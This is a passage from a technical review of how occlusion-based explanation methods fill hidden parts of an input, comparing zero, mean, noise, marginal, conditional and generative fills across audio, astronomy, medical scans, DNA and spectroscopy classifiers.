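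Three of the five fills compared were supposed to be nearly silent: zero, the lowest value in the dataset, and the lowest value in the excerpt. The other two, the excerpt's mean value and Gaussian noise, were supposed to be sound without distinctive features.

But zero doesn't mean silence in this kind of grid. The values are on a normalised logarithmic scale, where quiet sounds are negative, and Mishra and colleagues point out that filling with zeros may make quiet passages louder. If the normalisation subtracts the average of the training data, as is common, zero means average loudness. That would account for why the explanations made with zeros agreed more with those made with the mean than with the others.

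The noise fill may also differ from what it appears to be, because Mishra and colleagues normalised it with the means and standard deviations of the music. For example, if the music in a frequency band has a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 2, normalisation turns noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 into noise with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. This is a fairly steady sound that is much louder than usual for that band.

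Mishra and colleagues explained eight excerpts with all five fills. In seven of them, no segment ranked in the top three under every fill. Agreement across all five is a strict test, but the count is still seven without the dataset minimum, whose lists varied from run to run. In one excerpt, zero and the mean both selected segments 7, 8 and 9, while the excerpt's minimum selected 5, 1 and 0. Random sampling probably explains little of this disagreement, because SoundLIME used 70,000 random combinations for each explanation and ten segments allow only 1,024 different ones. On 1,800 further excerpts, the lists for noise and zero often had no segment in common.

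To decide which fill was best, Mishra and colleagues made excerpts in which they knew which segments contained singing. They took 50 songs with separate recordings of the voice and the instruments. In each instrumental excerpt, they replaced three of the ten time segments with the singing from the same moments. They made 2,000 excerpts and kept the 656 in which the network correctly detected singing. The table shows the share of these in which SoundLIME's top three segments included the ones with singing.

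| Fill | At least two of the three found | All three found |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the excerpt | 83.7% | about 34% |
| Zero | 80.8% | 23.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 80.0% | 18.4% |
| Minimum of the excerpt | 62.7% | 7.2% |

Every fill does better than choosing three segments at random, which would include at least two of the right ones 18% of the time and all three less than 1% of the time. Mishra and colleagues recommend the mean, which is only slightly better than zero and noise at finding two segments but clearly better at finding all three.

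The fill closest to silence did worst. It sets every frequency band to the value of the single quietest cell in the excerpt, so it is quieter than any real moment of the music, and it interrupts the sound abruptly for about 0.16 seconds. Also, the training examples without singing were mostly instrumental music, which a segment at average loudness probably resembles more than a silent one does.

### What the ground truth assumes

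Choosing a fill this way assumes that the network bases its prediction on the segments that contain singing. But it was trained only to classify the middle of an excerpt, so singing near the edges may have little influence. If one middle segment alone determined the prediction, the network would be expected to detect singing in about 30% of the excerpts, the share with singing in that segment, and it correctly detected singing in 33%.

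That may be a coincidence, and the explanations usually found at least two of the right segments, which suggests that the network uses more than the middle. But the network may have ignored some of the segments that SoundLIME missed. SoundLIME would then have been right to leave them out, and the fill would have scored lower because of an accurate explanation.

The assumption is more harmful when a classifier has learned the wrong thing. Suppose a singing detector responds to a drum pattern that often comes just before the voice. An accurate explanation would mark the drums, but this test would reject the fill that produced that explanation. The test is therefore safest for classifiers that people already have good reason to trust, where explanations are less needed.

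### Zeros in a sound wave

A classifier can also take the sound wave itself as input, as a long row of air pressure readings. In this format, zeros do mean silence. In *Explaining Speech Classification Models via Word-Level Audio Segments and Paralinguistic Features*, Pastor, Koudounas and colleagues (2023) hide one spoken word at a time by setting its readings to zero. Hiding "bedroom" in the command "Turn up the bedroom heat" lowered the probability of the correct location by 0.997. Speech contains pauses, so a silent gap is less strange in speech than in the middle of a song, although a real pause still contains some room noise.

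Adding noise to the gap would make it more realistic, but the noise itself could affect the prediction. Pastor and colleagues added white noise to whole commands, which lowered the probability of the predicted action by an average of 0.59 and that of the predicted object by 0.69. Changing the pitch lowered these probabilities by at most 0.04. The noise may have drowned out the words, and a fill would affect only one word. Still, these results don't justify assuming that noise is neutral for a speech classifier, and a noise fill should be no louder than the pauses in the same recording.

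### Removing frequencies

Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, avoid leaving gaps in time. Their tool, FreqReX, applies the search method of ReX to frequencies. It uses the Fourier transform to express a recording as a sum of pure tones that each last for the whole recording, about 240,000 of them for a 30-second piece of music. FreqReX hides a tone by leaving it out of the sum. Kelly and Chockler argue that this gives audio a natural neutral value that images lack, and that the altered recordings are less likely to be out-of-distribution.

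Leaving out a tone is the same as setting its strength to zero, so FreqReX still uses a zero fill. Removing one tone has an advantage over silencing a moment, because the remaining sound is continuous, with no sudden gap. But FreqReX seldom removes only one tone. It looks for a small set of frequencies that is enough for the classifier to predict the same genre, and for some combinations of classifier and genre this set averaged 0.11% of the frequencies, or about 260 tones. A real recording has at least faint noise at nearly every frequency, so a microphone could not produce one in which 99.9% of the frequencies are exactly zero.

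Kelly and Chockler also overlaid the selected frequencies from many pieces of the same genre. Three of their five genre classifiers still classified a mixture from 99 classical pieces as classical, even though such mixtures do not sound like music to a person. How the mixtures sound is weak evidence against the fill, because 99 complete pieces played at once would hardly sound like music either. But as with the mostly empty pictures from ReX, the fact that an altered input keeps the right class does not prove that it is plausible.

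Kelly and Chockler's results for the opposite case are more informative. They removed the frequencies that were both sufficient and necessary for the original genre and classified what was left. One classifier labelled 409 of these remainders hip-hop, although the dataset has only 1,000 pieces in ten genres. Another, built on the same base model, labelled 280 hip-hop. Two others labelled most of them classical, and only one classifier's labels were spread more evenly.

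FreqReX selects frequencies whose removal changes the predicted genre, so a remainder cannot keep its original genre. But if removal were neutral, we would not expect a classifier to assign so many remainders to one genre. The favoured genre also differs between classifiers given music from the same dataset, so it probably reflects how each classifier responds to missing frequencies. Black squares cause the same kind of drift when they lead a classifier to label photographs as "crossword puzzles".

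### Starlight

In some data, zero is a reasonable blank. *ExoMiner* (Valizadegan, Martinho et al., 2021) classifies signals from the Kepler space telescope, which measured the brightness of stars over time. A planet that passes in front of its star dims it slightly once per orbit. The paper rescales each brightness curve so that its median is 0 and its lowest point is −1. A row of zeros then represents a star at its usual brightness with no planet in front of it, which is what the telescope would record apart from noise.

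ExoMiner has a separate branch for each of several views of the signal. To explain a prediction, Valizadegan and colleagues set the input of one branch at a time to zero and measure how the planet score changes. This is a problem for the branch that compares odd-numbered dips with even-numbered ones. Two stars that eclipse each other can produce alternating deep and shallow dips, so a difference in depth is evidence against a planet. The branch processes both sets of dips with the same layers and subtracts one result from the other. Setting both inputs to zero therefore gives a difference of zero, the same as for a planet whose dips are all equally deep.

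The fill therefore counts as a passed test when it should count as a missing one. For one false signal with a planet score of 0.013, setting this branch to zero raised the score by 0.696. Part of that rise may come from removing evidence against a planet and part from adding evidence for one, and the score doesn't show how much comes from each. Valizadegan and colleagues acknowledge that zeros have a different meaning in this branch.

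A possible improvement that has been suggested is noise sensitivity mapping, which adds noise to a short window of the curve and slides the window along. This creates no sharp edges that could bias the classifier, but adding noise to a dip doesn't remove it. If the dip has a depth of 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 leaves it visible, while noise with a standard deviation of 1 hides it but makes the star look very unstable. In the odd-even branch, independent noise in the two views would also create a difference between them, which is evidence against a planet, whereas zeros bias that branch toward one.

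Valizadegan and colleagues left noise maps to future work, and *ExoMiner++* (2025), the paper on the classifier's next version, lists no section on explaining predictions. Their data preparation already contains another possible fill. To estimate the slow changes in a star's brightness, they cut out each dip and join the two ends with a straight line. If noise were added to match the rest of the curve, this line would be much like the fill in SpecReX.

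In *Exploring the interpretability of deep neural networks used for gravitational lens finding*, Jacobs, Glazebrook and colleagues (2021) hide parts of telescope images by setting pixels to zero. Their networks are trained to find galaxies whose gravity bends the light of a more distant galaxy into arcs. If the sky's glow has already been subtracted from the images, zero matches the average of empty sky but lacks its noise. Jacobs and colleagues made the positive training examples by adding simulated arcs to real pictures of galaxies. For these examples, the original picture is a better blank because it shows exactly what the hidden region would contain without the arcs.

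### Scans and DNA

In medical scans, no single value means "nothing here" throughout the body. The usual scale for computed tomography (CT) gives air a value of −1,000 and water a value of 0, and soft tissues such as the liver lie slightly above 0. A patch with the value of air differs little from healthy lung, but in the liver it would look like a pocket of gas. A patch of zeros in the liver would look like fluid, as in a cyst. This is one reason to fill the patch with healthy-looking tissue instead of a single fixed value.

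DNA has no empty value. Classifiers of DNA usually receive each letter as four numbers, with a 1 for whichever of A, C, G or T is present and 0 for the other three. Four zeros match none of the letters, so they probably appear in a classifier's training data, if at all, only where the sequencing machine failed to read a letter.

Genomics researchers therefore often use shuffled copies of the sequence as the reference. Shuffling keeps the number of each letter but breaks up motifs, the short patterns to which proteins bind. A stricter version also preserves how often each pair of adjacent letters occurs. This matters because in human DNA, for example, G follows C much less often than it would by chance.

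A shuffled sequence can still contain a motif by accident. If all four letters are equally common, a particular six-letter pattern has a 1 in 4,096 chance of starting at any given position, so about one in five random sequences of 1,000 letters will contain it. Averaging over many shuffles reduces the effect. Shuffling does not help if the class depends on the sequence's composition, such as a high share of C and G, because every shuffled copy has the same composition.

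### Spectra with gaps already filled

A bridged gap may be less unusual for a classifier whose training data already contain bridged gaps. In *PlasticAnalytics*, Levermore, Kelly and Wright (2026) identify tiny plastic particles from Raman and infrared spectra. Their software removes cosmic-ray spikes from the Raman spectra and the absorption band of atmospheric carbon dioxide from the infrared spectra, and bridges each gap with a smooth curve based on the surrounding readings. It then rescales and smooths the whole spectrum, and the network trains on the result.

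These examples cover only certain gaps. Cosmic-ray spikes can occur anywhere, but they are very narrow. The carbon dioxide gap is longer, but it is always in the same place. It runs from 2,288 to 2,392 cm⁻¹, or about 29 of a spectrum's 1,000 readings, and hiding it again would hardly change the input. A bridge of the same length across a plastic's main peak would still be unlike these examples, and SpecReX needs bridges many times longer.

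The noise in SpecReX's fill would also be too rough for these spectra, because the software smooths them after filling the gaps. Adding the noise before smoothing would avoid this.

Not every instrument covers the full range, so the software also fills the missing ends of some spectra with the mean intensity of the spectrum's class. The fill therefore depends on the correct answer, and the network could learn to recognise a plastic by its padding. The method also has no obvious equivalent for a particle whose class is unknown.

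### Why a blank may not suit another instrument

The number zero has a different meaning in almost every one of these datasets, as the table shows.

| Input to the classifier | Meaning of zero |
|---|---|
| Raman spectrum in photon counts | No light at all, not even background |
| Rescaled EEG channel | The average voltage, without any fluctuation |
| Sound wave | Silence without room noise |
| Normalised mel-spectrogram | Probably average loudness |
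| Rescaled brightness of a star | Usual brightness, with no planet in front |
| CT scan | Water |
| DNA letters as four numbers | No letter |

Whether a blank is suitable depends on what the instrument records in the absence of a signal and on how that recording is later processed. Both differ between instruments. A sine wave that imitates hum in an EEG would look like a row of evenly spaced peaks in a Raman spectrum. A straight line suits a short gap between Raman peaks, but no sleeper's EEG stays that flat for 30 seconds. Even for a single instrument, a blank that suits the raw readings can be wrong for readings that have been filtered, smoothed or rescaled.

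What counts as an empty signal also depends on the classifier's task. Chin muscles can go quiet and a microphone can record silence, but quiet chin muscles are a sign of REM sleep, and music isn't silent between sung phrases.

Real recordings of nothing seem to be the best source of fills, and some instruments produce many of them, but a classifier may not be trained to recognise them. When Levermore and colleagues scan a surface for plastic particles, much of the image contains no particle. They trained a program to find these empty spots, using 127,675 pixels labelled by hand. Spectra from the empty spots have the right background and noise for the instrument, but the program removes them before classification, so the network that identifies plastics does not train on them. The Raman version of that network has ten classes, all plastics, so it would have to assign even a perfect blank to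 one of them.

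## Should the fill be a blank or a likely value?

A blank represents absence. If we replace a Raman peak with a slightly noisy line, the classifier receives a spectrum without that peak, and a missing peak can be evidence too. We can instead treat the hidden part as unknown by drawing values it might have had, running the classifier on each version and averaging the scores. A marginal fill draws those values from the whole dataset, ignoring the rest of the input, while a conditional fill draws values that are likely given the visible part.

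*InstaSHAP* (2025) lists a fixed reference value, the marginal distribution and the conditional distribution as the three most popular ways to remove a feature. These methods can give very different results for the same classifier and input.

### One peak, three fills

Let v be the visible values, h the values put in the hidden part, and f_c(v, h) the classifier's score for class c. The two averages are

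marginal score = Σ p(h) × f_c(v, h)

conditional score = Σ p(h | v) × f_c(v, h)

The sums run over all possible values of the hidden part. The weight p(h) is how often those values occur in the whole dataset, and p(h | v) is how often they occur among inputs with the same visible part. In practice, a program averages the scores of a limited number of samples.

Suppose a classifier scores a spectrum 0.9 if it contains peak A and 0.1 if it does not, regardless of anything else. Half of all spectra contain peak A, but 95% of spectra with another peak, B, also contain A. We take a spectrum with both peaks, which scores 0.9, and hide A but leave B visible.

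| Fill | Chance that the fill contains peak A | Average score | Drop from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank | 0% | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Marginal | 50% | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Conditional | 95% | 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86 | 0.04 |

If p is the chance that the fill puts the peak back, the drop is always 0.8 × (1 − p).

All three drops are correct, but they measure different things. The drop of 0.8 is the difference between having the peak and not having it. The drop of 0.4 is the difference between this spectrum and the average over the dataset. The drop of 0.04 is how much peak A adds once the rest of the spectrum is known, which is very little because B makes A almost certain. A reader who sees 0.04 on an attribution map may conclude that the classifier hardly uses peak A, when it uses nothing else.

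The marginal result depends on how common the peak is. If only 1% of spectra contained A, the drop would be 0.79, almost the same as with a blank. A hidden tumour would therefore seem more important if the fill came from a screening programme, where tumours are rare, than if it came from a training set where half the patients have one.

The conditional result depends on how consistently the peaks appear together. Many molecules produce several Raman bands. If A and B came from the same molecule and always appeared together, a conditional fill would always restore A, and the drop would be zero however heavily the classifier relied on A. A blank would instead produce an impossible spectrum, with B but without A.

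Averaging the scores is also different from filling with an average. Filling peak A with the dataset mean gives a peak of about half the usual height, and the example doesn't show how the classifier would score that. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) points out that the two procedures agree for a linear classifier.

### Sampling a patch from its surroundings

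Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, made conditional fills practical for photographs. An earlier method by Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had averaged over the possible values of a hidden feature, but it used marginal fills because the conditional probabilities were too hard to model. Zintgraf and colleagues simplified the problem by assuming that a pixel depends mainly on its neighbours and that this dependence is the same everywhere in the picture.

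Their program hides a square of 10 by 10 pixels and looks at the surrounding square of 14 by 14, which leaves a frame of 96 visible pixels. It draws ten possible contents for the hidden square from a multivariate normal distribution, a bell curve for many related values at once, given the pixels in the frame. It then averages the class probability over the ten versions and computes

weight of evidence = log₂ odds(original) − log₂ odds(average)

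where the odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p). For peak A, this gives 6.3 with a blank, 3.2 with a marginal fill and 0.55 with a conditional one. The program moves the square across the picture and averages the results wherever positions overlap.

Zintgraf and colleagues also used marginal fills, which they copied from the same position in other photographs. In a picture of a saxophone, the marginal fills gave high importance to many pixels that are easy to predict from their neighbours. The conditional fills gave maps that concentrated more on the object. With a conditional fill, a pixel counts as important only if it is both relevant to the class and hard to predict from its neighbours.

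Zintgraf and colleagues prefer the conditional maps, but they compared the two kinds only by eye. A more focused map isn't necessarily more accurate, since the classifier may well have used the predictable parts of the saxophone. The method also took 20 to 70 minutes per picture, depending on the network.

The result also depends on how much of the input the filling model uses. A frame two pixels wide shows the local colour and texture but not what the object is. A similar model for spectra would be given a few readings on either side of peak A, but not peak B. It would restore A about half of the time, so the drop would be about 0.4 instead of 0.04. The line in SpecReX never restores a peak that lies wholly inside the gap, so it acts as a blank.

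Ten samples can also be too few. In the peak example, there is a 60% chance that all ten conditional samples contain A, in which case the measured drop is zero. Zintgraf and colleagues saw no significant difference with more samples, but their fills varied only in local texture.

### Generative models that complete the picture

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, filled in removed pixels using networks that take everything still visible as input. The strongest was a generative adversarial network (GAN), trained to fill holes in photographs against a second network trained to distinguish its results from real pictures. Their method, FIDO, searches for the smallest set of pixels that keeps the classifier's score high when the GAN fills in the rest.

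They tested six fills on 50,000 ImageNet pictures with two measures, and lower is better on both. The localisation error is the share of pictures in which a box around the marked pixels does not match the box a person drew around the object. For the saliency metric, they cropped the picture to the box around the marked pixels, enlarged the crop and classified it again. The score is low when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises the object.

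| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (a simpler generative network) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN fill did best on one measure and worst on the other. Chang and colleagues explain that FIDO needs only a few pixels with this fill, so its boxes are often smaller than the object. But FIDO may need so few because the GAN repaints the rest of the object from them. The smallest set of pixels would then show what the GAN needs to reconstruct a duck, which may be less than the classifier needs to recognise one.

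Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, found signs of this. When they removed everything except the bird from photographs and had the same GAN fill in the rest, it painted feathers and beaks into the background. It had learned to fill holes in scenes, not to invent a scene around a cut-out object. SpecReX would have the same problem with a generative fill, because its search keeps a short stretch of the input and fills everything else.

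Agarwal and Nguyen therefore used the GAN to fill in the regions of a picture whose importance they wanted to measure, and left the rest intact. First they removed the bird from 1,000 photographs and checked how often a classifier still named the right species. Its accuracy was 92.3% on the originals, 26.4% with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it greyed out, 8.9% with the GAN's fill and 4.4% with random noise.

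They conclude that the GAN removes evidence better than blur or grey. That is probably true, but noise lowered accuracy further, perhaps because it pushed predictions towards other classes. Some of the remaining 8.9% may come from the habitat, which the GAN was supposed to leave unchanged. As with the hum in the sleep recordings, a larger effect doesn't mean that a fill is more neutral.

Two other results are more informative. When Agarwal and Nguyen placed a grey square outside the box around the object, the class probability changed by 0.09 on average, compared with 0.04 when the GAN filled the same square. About a fifth of the pictures that LIME partly greyed out were labelled "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-wood" (a mushroom). With the GAN's realistic fills, the labels were spread almost evenly over the classes.

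The attribution maps improved less. The localisation error fell from 41.9% to 39.0% for sliding occlusion, from 28.1% to 26.6% for LIME, and only from 24.4% to 24.0% for a method that searches for a small mask. Even with the GAN, sliding occlusion was hardly better than drawing the box around the whole picture, which gives an error of about 39%.

### When the filling model is wrong

A conditional fill makes the explanation depend on a second model. If that model gives peak A an 80% chance instead of 95%, the drop rises from 0.04 to 0.16. The attribution map then shows the peak as four times as important, although the classifier hasn't changed. With a blank, the drop is 0.8 however likely the other peaks make peak A.

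Chang and colleagues acknowledged that their explanations are limited by the quality of the generative model, and expected better models to reduce the problem. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses a much stronger model, Stable Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The method repaints the regions that an attribution map ranks highest and steers them towards the class that the classifier ranked second. If the map is right, repainting a small area should change the prediction to that class.

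The paper reports that its test leaves out some of the finer ImageNet classes because Stable Diffusion cannot depict them. The test uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels because the model fills isolated pixels poorly. It stops at 50% of the picture missing because, beyond that, the model often just adds a second object of the new class. That object may change the prediction even if the map marked the wrong region.

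A better fill model does not solve the problem of restored evidence, and may make it worse. The more accurately it infers the hidden part, the more evidence it puts back, as when a generative model repaints the snow behind a husky. In the peak example, the drop of 0.04 comes from a perfect conditional model.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* also warns that generative fills are complex and can introduce artefacts, but it did not test any. Its comparison used average values as replacements in images and tables, and deleted words from text.

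### Healthy tissue as a blank

In medical imaging, researchers often train the filling model to replace the masked region with healthy tissue. *Domain aware medical image classifier interpretation by counterfactual impact analysis* (2020) does this with partial convolutions, which compute each value only from the visible pixels under the filter. Each layer fills in the positions with at least one visible neighbour, so the masked region shrinks from the edge inwards. The training loss penalises wrong pixels, unnatural texture, implausible anatomy and visible seams.

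*IBO* uses a diffusion model for microscope images of lymph nodes and trains it only on normal tissue. The training images contain no tumours, so the model should not generate one, even if the surroundings suggest it. Likewise, a model trained only on spectra without peak A would always leave the peak out, and the drop would be 0.8. These fills are blanks because they stand for absence, even though they match their surroundings as conditional fills do.

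*Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis* (2020) includes a control for the effect of the fill on a breast X-ray classifier. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen image with a mass higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.89 on the original images. Repainting masses lowered the AUC to 0.83, but repainting tissue in healthy images lowered it only to 0.88, so the fill itself did little harm.

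If the classifier relied only on the masses and the fill removed them completely, its AUC should drop to about 0.5. A higher AUC means that either the classifier also uses signs elsewhere in the breast or the repainted images still contain some evidence of the masses. We cannot tell which from the AUC alone.

### Missing frequencies in musical notes

In *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Black-box Model Decisions* (2021), Kolek, Nguyen and colleagues applied a conditional fill to single notes from musical instruments. They described each note by the strength (magnitude) and phase of its frequencies, and trained a network to fill in hidden frequencies from the visible ones. They then searched for a small set of frequencies that kept the classifier's scores nearly unchanged.

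The classifier relied on frequencies between 30 and 60 Hz for a guitar note and between 100 and 230 Hz for a bass note. Some of these frequencies mattered even though they were almost silent in the original, which Kolek and colleagues take as a sign that the classifier responds to their absence. Filling them with silence would barely change the input and so make them look unimportant. A conditional fill can reveal their role because it sometimes puts sound there.

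Kolek and colleagues also hid all the magnitudes or all the phases of an instrument's notes. Phase mattered for most instruments, but only magnitude mattered for strings. Neither seemed to matter much for mallet instruments. They suspect their penalty for large sets was too strong in that case. They trained the filling network until its output looked satisfactory and didn't compare it with other fills, so it is unclear how much these results depend on the choice of fill.

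### Credit for a peak that the classifier ignores

Conditional fills can also give credit to features that a classifier does not use. This cannot happen if we hide only one region at a time, because hiding peak B while peak A is visible leaves the score at 0.9 whatever the fill. But it can happen with SHAP, which also hides both peaks together and adds them back in both orders.

With nothing visible, the average score is 0.5. If we add A first, the score rises to 0.9, and adding B then changes nothing. If we add B first, a conditional fill raises the score to 0.86, because B makes A likely, and adding A then raises it by 0.04. Averaging over the two orders gives A 0.22 and B 0.18. With a marginal fill, A gets 0.4 and B gets 0.

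Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider this a mistake in the definition of SHAP. They use Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. If we observe peak B in a sample, we learn that A is probably there too. If we type peak B into the classifier's input, we learn nothing about A. They argue that an explanation of a classifier should describe how its inputs affect its output, so we should treat the visible values as set. The hidden values then keep their usual distribution, and drawing from it is the marginal fill.

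This argument needs no knowledge of how A and B are related in the real world, because it concerns only cause and effect inside the computer. It also means that the marginal fills in Kernel SHAP, used as an approximation to conditional ones, were already the right choice. Janzing and colleagues wrote the paper partly to dissuade others from changing the method to approximate conditional fills more closely.

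Janzing and colleagues tested both fills on linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its weight times the difference between its value and the mean. In 1,000 runs with data from smartphone motion sensors, the marginal fill came closer to this contribution. But for a linear model, the marginal fill gives this contribution by definition, apart from sampling error. The experiment therefore shows how far conditional fills can depart from their preferred definition, but not that the definition is right.

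### The case for realistic inputs

A linear model follows the same rule for every input, but a neural network may behave unpredictably on combinations of values that never occur together. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) give this as their main objection to marginal fills. In a spectrum, a marginal fill could put a stretch with a high background in the middle of a low one, creating a step at each end.

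Frye and colleagues demonstrated the problem using an outlier detector that made no mistakes. They generated 10,000 points of 20 numbers each. In a normal point, all the numbers lie near 0 or all lie near 1. In an outlier, the first five lie near the opposite value from the rest, so a correct explanation should rank those five highest.

With marginal fills, a quarter of the explanations were wrong even when the numbers had very little noise, and two-thirds were wrong at the highest noise level. Conditional fills caused far fewer errors. A marginal fill can create an outlier by keeping some numbers near 0 and taking the others from a point whose numbers lie near 1. The detector correctly flags this outlier, and the explanation then identifies the wrong numbers as the cause. These results are stronger evidence than the linear experiments because the right answer follows from how Frye and colleagues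 built the outliers.

In their other main example, on discrimination, they trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for changing its output when only the person's sex changed. The new network made the same prediction as the old one for 98.5% of people. The importance of sex fell to zero with marginal fills, but the two networks' explanations remained similar with conditional fills.

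Frye and colleagues conclude that marginal fills can hide bias. Janzing and colleagues could reply that the new network does ignore the entry for sex, presumably because it can infer much the same information from other entries. Both descriptions are accurate, but they answer different questions. The marginal result shows whether deleting that entry would change the predictions, while the conditional result is more useful for investigating whether the predictions still differ by sex.

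### True to the model or true to the data

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. They call a marginal fill "true to the model" because it credits only the features the model uses, and a conditional fill "true to the data" because it shares credit among features that carry the same information. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. The conditional fill also credited body mass index, which was not an input to the model.

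Chen and colleagues illustrate marginal fills with an applicant who has been refused a bank loan and wants to know what to change. They ranked each applicant's features with both fills, set up to ten of the top features to their average values and recorded how far the predicted risk of default fell. It fell much more with the marginal ranking. This is expected, since a marginal fill ranks the features of a linear model by how much setting them to the average changes the output. But the marginal ranking is also the one the applicant needs, because changing a feature that the bank's model ignores would not help.

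Their example for conditional fills is the search for genes that affect a drug's success. They took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a lasso, a linear model that tends to use one gene from a group of similar ones and leave out the others. The conditional ranking identified more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to those the lasso had left out.

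Chen and colleagues also found an alternative to the conditional fill that worked about as well. They trained an elastic net, a linear model that spreads its weights over similar genes, and explained it with marginal fills. This took seconds, compared with six hours for the conditional calculation. Neither fill can show that a gene causes the response, because a fill changes only the classifier's input. *Null importance* (2026) defines causal relevance by what happens to the real outcome when someone changes the feature.

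Occlusion usually aims to explain a classifier, and for that purpose Chen and colleagues favour being true to the model. Even so, a neural network's outputs for unrealistic inputs may not be meaningful. The two fills give the same result if the features are independent, so they suggest describing inputs by independent underlying factors. In a Raman spectrum, these might be the amounts of each chemical. Subtracting one chemical's contribution would remove all of its peaks together and avoid impossible combinations, provided that its spectrum is known and the amounts vary independently.

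### Estimating what is likely

Conditional fills are hard to get right even for simple data. Frye and colleagues used a table of ten yes-or-no answers about drug use, which was small enough for them to calculate the conditional probabilities directly from the data. They measured how well each method predicted the classifier's output on the full input from only part of that input. The mean squared error was 0.0634 with marginal fills, 0.0536 with a generative model and 0.0436 with the calculated probabilities. The generative model achieved about half of the improvement that the calculated probabilities did. A network that they trained to predict the average score without producing any fills reached 0.0441.

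Work on conditional fills continues, especially for tables. *shapr* (2025) provides them in R and Python, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large pretrained networks for the estimates. But better estimates may not help the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) found that conditional explanations made human analysts more confident but no more accurate.

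*MotionBench-XAI* (2026) recommends checking how well a model recovers hidden values before using it to fill them in. For heart recordings (ECGs), its models recovered a hidden lead, one of the standard views of the heart's electrical activity, almost perfectly from the others. Some leads are simple sums or differences of others, so hiding one removes no information. A conditional fill therefore gives each lead little credit, even if the classifier uses it heavily. The models could not reliably fill in a hidden stretch of time. If no model passes the check, *MotionBench-XAI* advises using a standard fill and interpreting the result as marginal, because an exact marginal answer is more useful than an inaccurate conditional one.

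## How much does the choice of fill change the explanation?

If an explanation method hides parts of the input, the fill it uses changes the attribution map. Researchers then often test the map by hiding the parts it marks as important, as ROAR and ROAD do, and the fill used in that test changes the map's score. The two fills can differ, so readers can't tell from a ranking of explanation methods whether a method did well because of its map or because of the test.

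### How the map changes

The effect on the map is easy to see in the formula for integrated gradients. If x_i is a value in the input and r_i the value in the same place in the reference input, then

contribution of value i = (x_i − r_i) × average sensitivity of the score to value i along the path

A value that equals the reference gets a contribution of zero. The black feathers of a black grouse therefore get zero with a black reference, and the snow behind a husky gets zero with a white one, however much the classifier relies on them. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, compared several references for image classifiers and found that each one carries its own assumption about what a missing feature is, and that the choice can change the map significantly.

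Expected Gradients averages over many inputs from the training data instead of using a single reference. According to *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), the method often overrates irrelevant background. This may be because the formula includes the factor x_i − r_i, which is rarely zero for a patch of sky, since most other photographs have something different in the same place. Even a slight sensitivity to the sky then produces a visible score.

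For tabular data, *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions* (2021) provided the first comparison of common fills and found that the choice can greatly affect the quality of the attributions. This is unsurprising because a zero means different things in different columns. In an age column it means a newborn, while in a debt column it may describe most of the people in the table.

Some fills change the map by hiding too little. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways to colour the hidden segments of a picture: six fixed colours, a random colour for each segment, and each segment's own average colour. The average colour hid less than any of the fixed colours did, and the gap grew with the number of segments. Small segments are nearly uniform, so their average is close to the original pixels, and filling a one-pixel segment with its average changes nothing.

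Benchmarks with known answers don't settle which map is right, because their answers also depend on a fill. *XAI-Units* (2025) tests explanation methods on models simple enough that a formula gives the correct contributions. By default, it calculates those contributions relative to zero, on the grounds that people typically consider zero neutral. For the toy spectrum at the beginning, the correct contribution of the third reading would then be −1. A method that fills with the mean gives 2, which the benchmark would count as an error, although both numbers correctly describe the same classifier.

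### Other settings that change the map

Two explanation tools usually differ in more than their fill. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) varied the parts of RISE, a method that hides random combinations of cells in a 7 by 7 grid and scores each cell by the average class probability when that cell is visible. RISE also softens the edges of the hidden cells and uses these soft edges to give each pixel its own score. Pihlgren and Främling combined different ways of dividing the picture, choosing what to hide and calculating the scores, which gave more than 300 variants. They tested these on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, using nearly a billion classifier runs.

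The scale for rating the maps gives a random map 0% and the theoretical best 100%. With at least 4,000 random combinations per picture, the formulas from LIME, SHAP, RISE and an older method all scored between 24.0% and 25.8%. When the combinations instead hid either very few segments or nearly all of them, which resembles the default in Kernel SHAP, the same formulas scored between 14.7% and 18.8%. Segments that follow the contours of the picture did better than a grid, and scoring each pixel separately did better than giving each segment one score.

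The formula mattered more when there were few samples. With 50 random combinations, RISE scored 16.0% and LIME 6.8%. But most of the differences came from settings that papers seldom examine.

Pihlgren and Främling always filled with the average colour of ImageNet, so their results don't measure how that fill compares with these other settings. They do show why a comparison of fills has to keep everything else constant, which the tests of SpecReX against SHAP did not do.

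### Scoring a map by hiding readings in two orders

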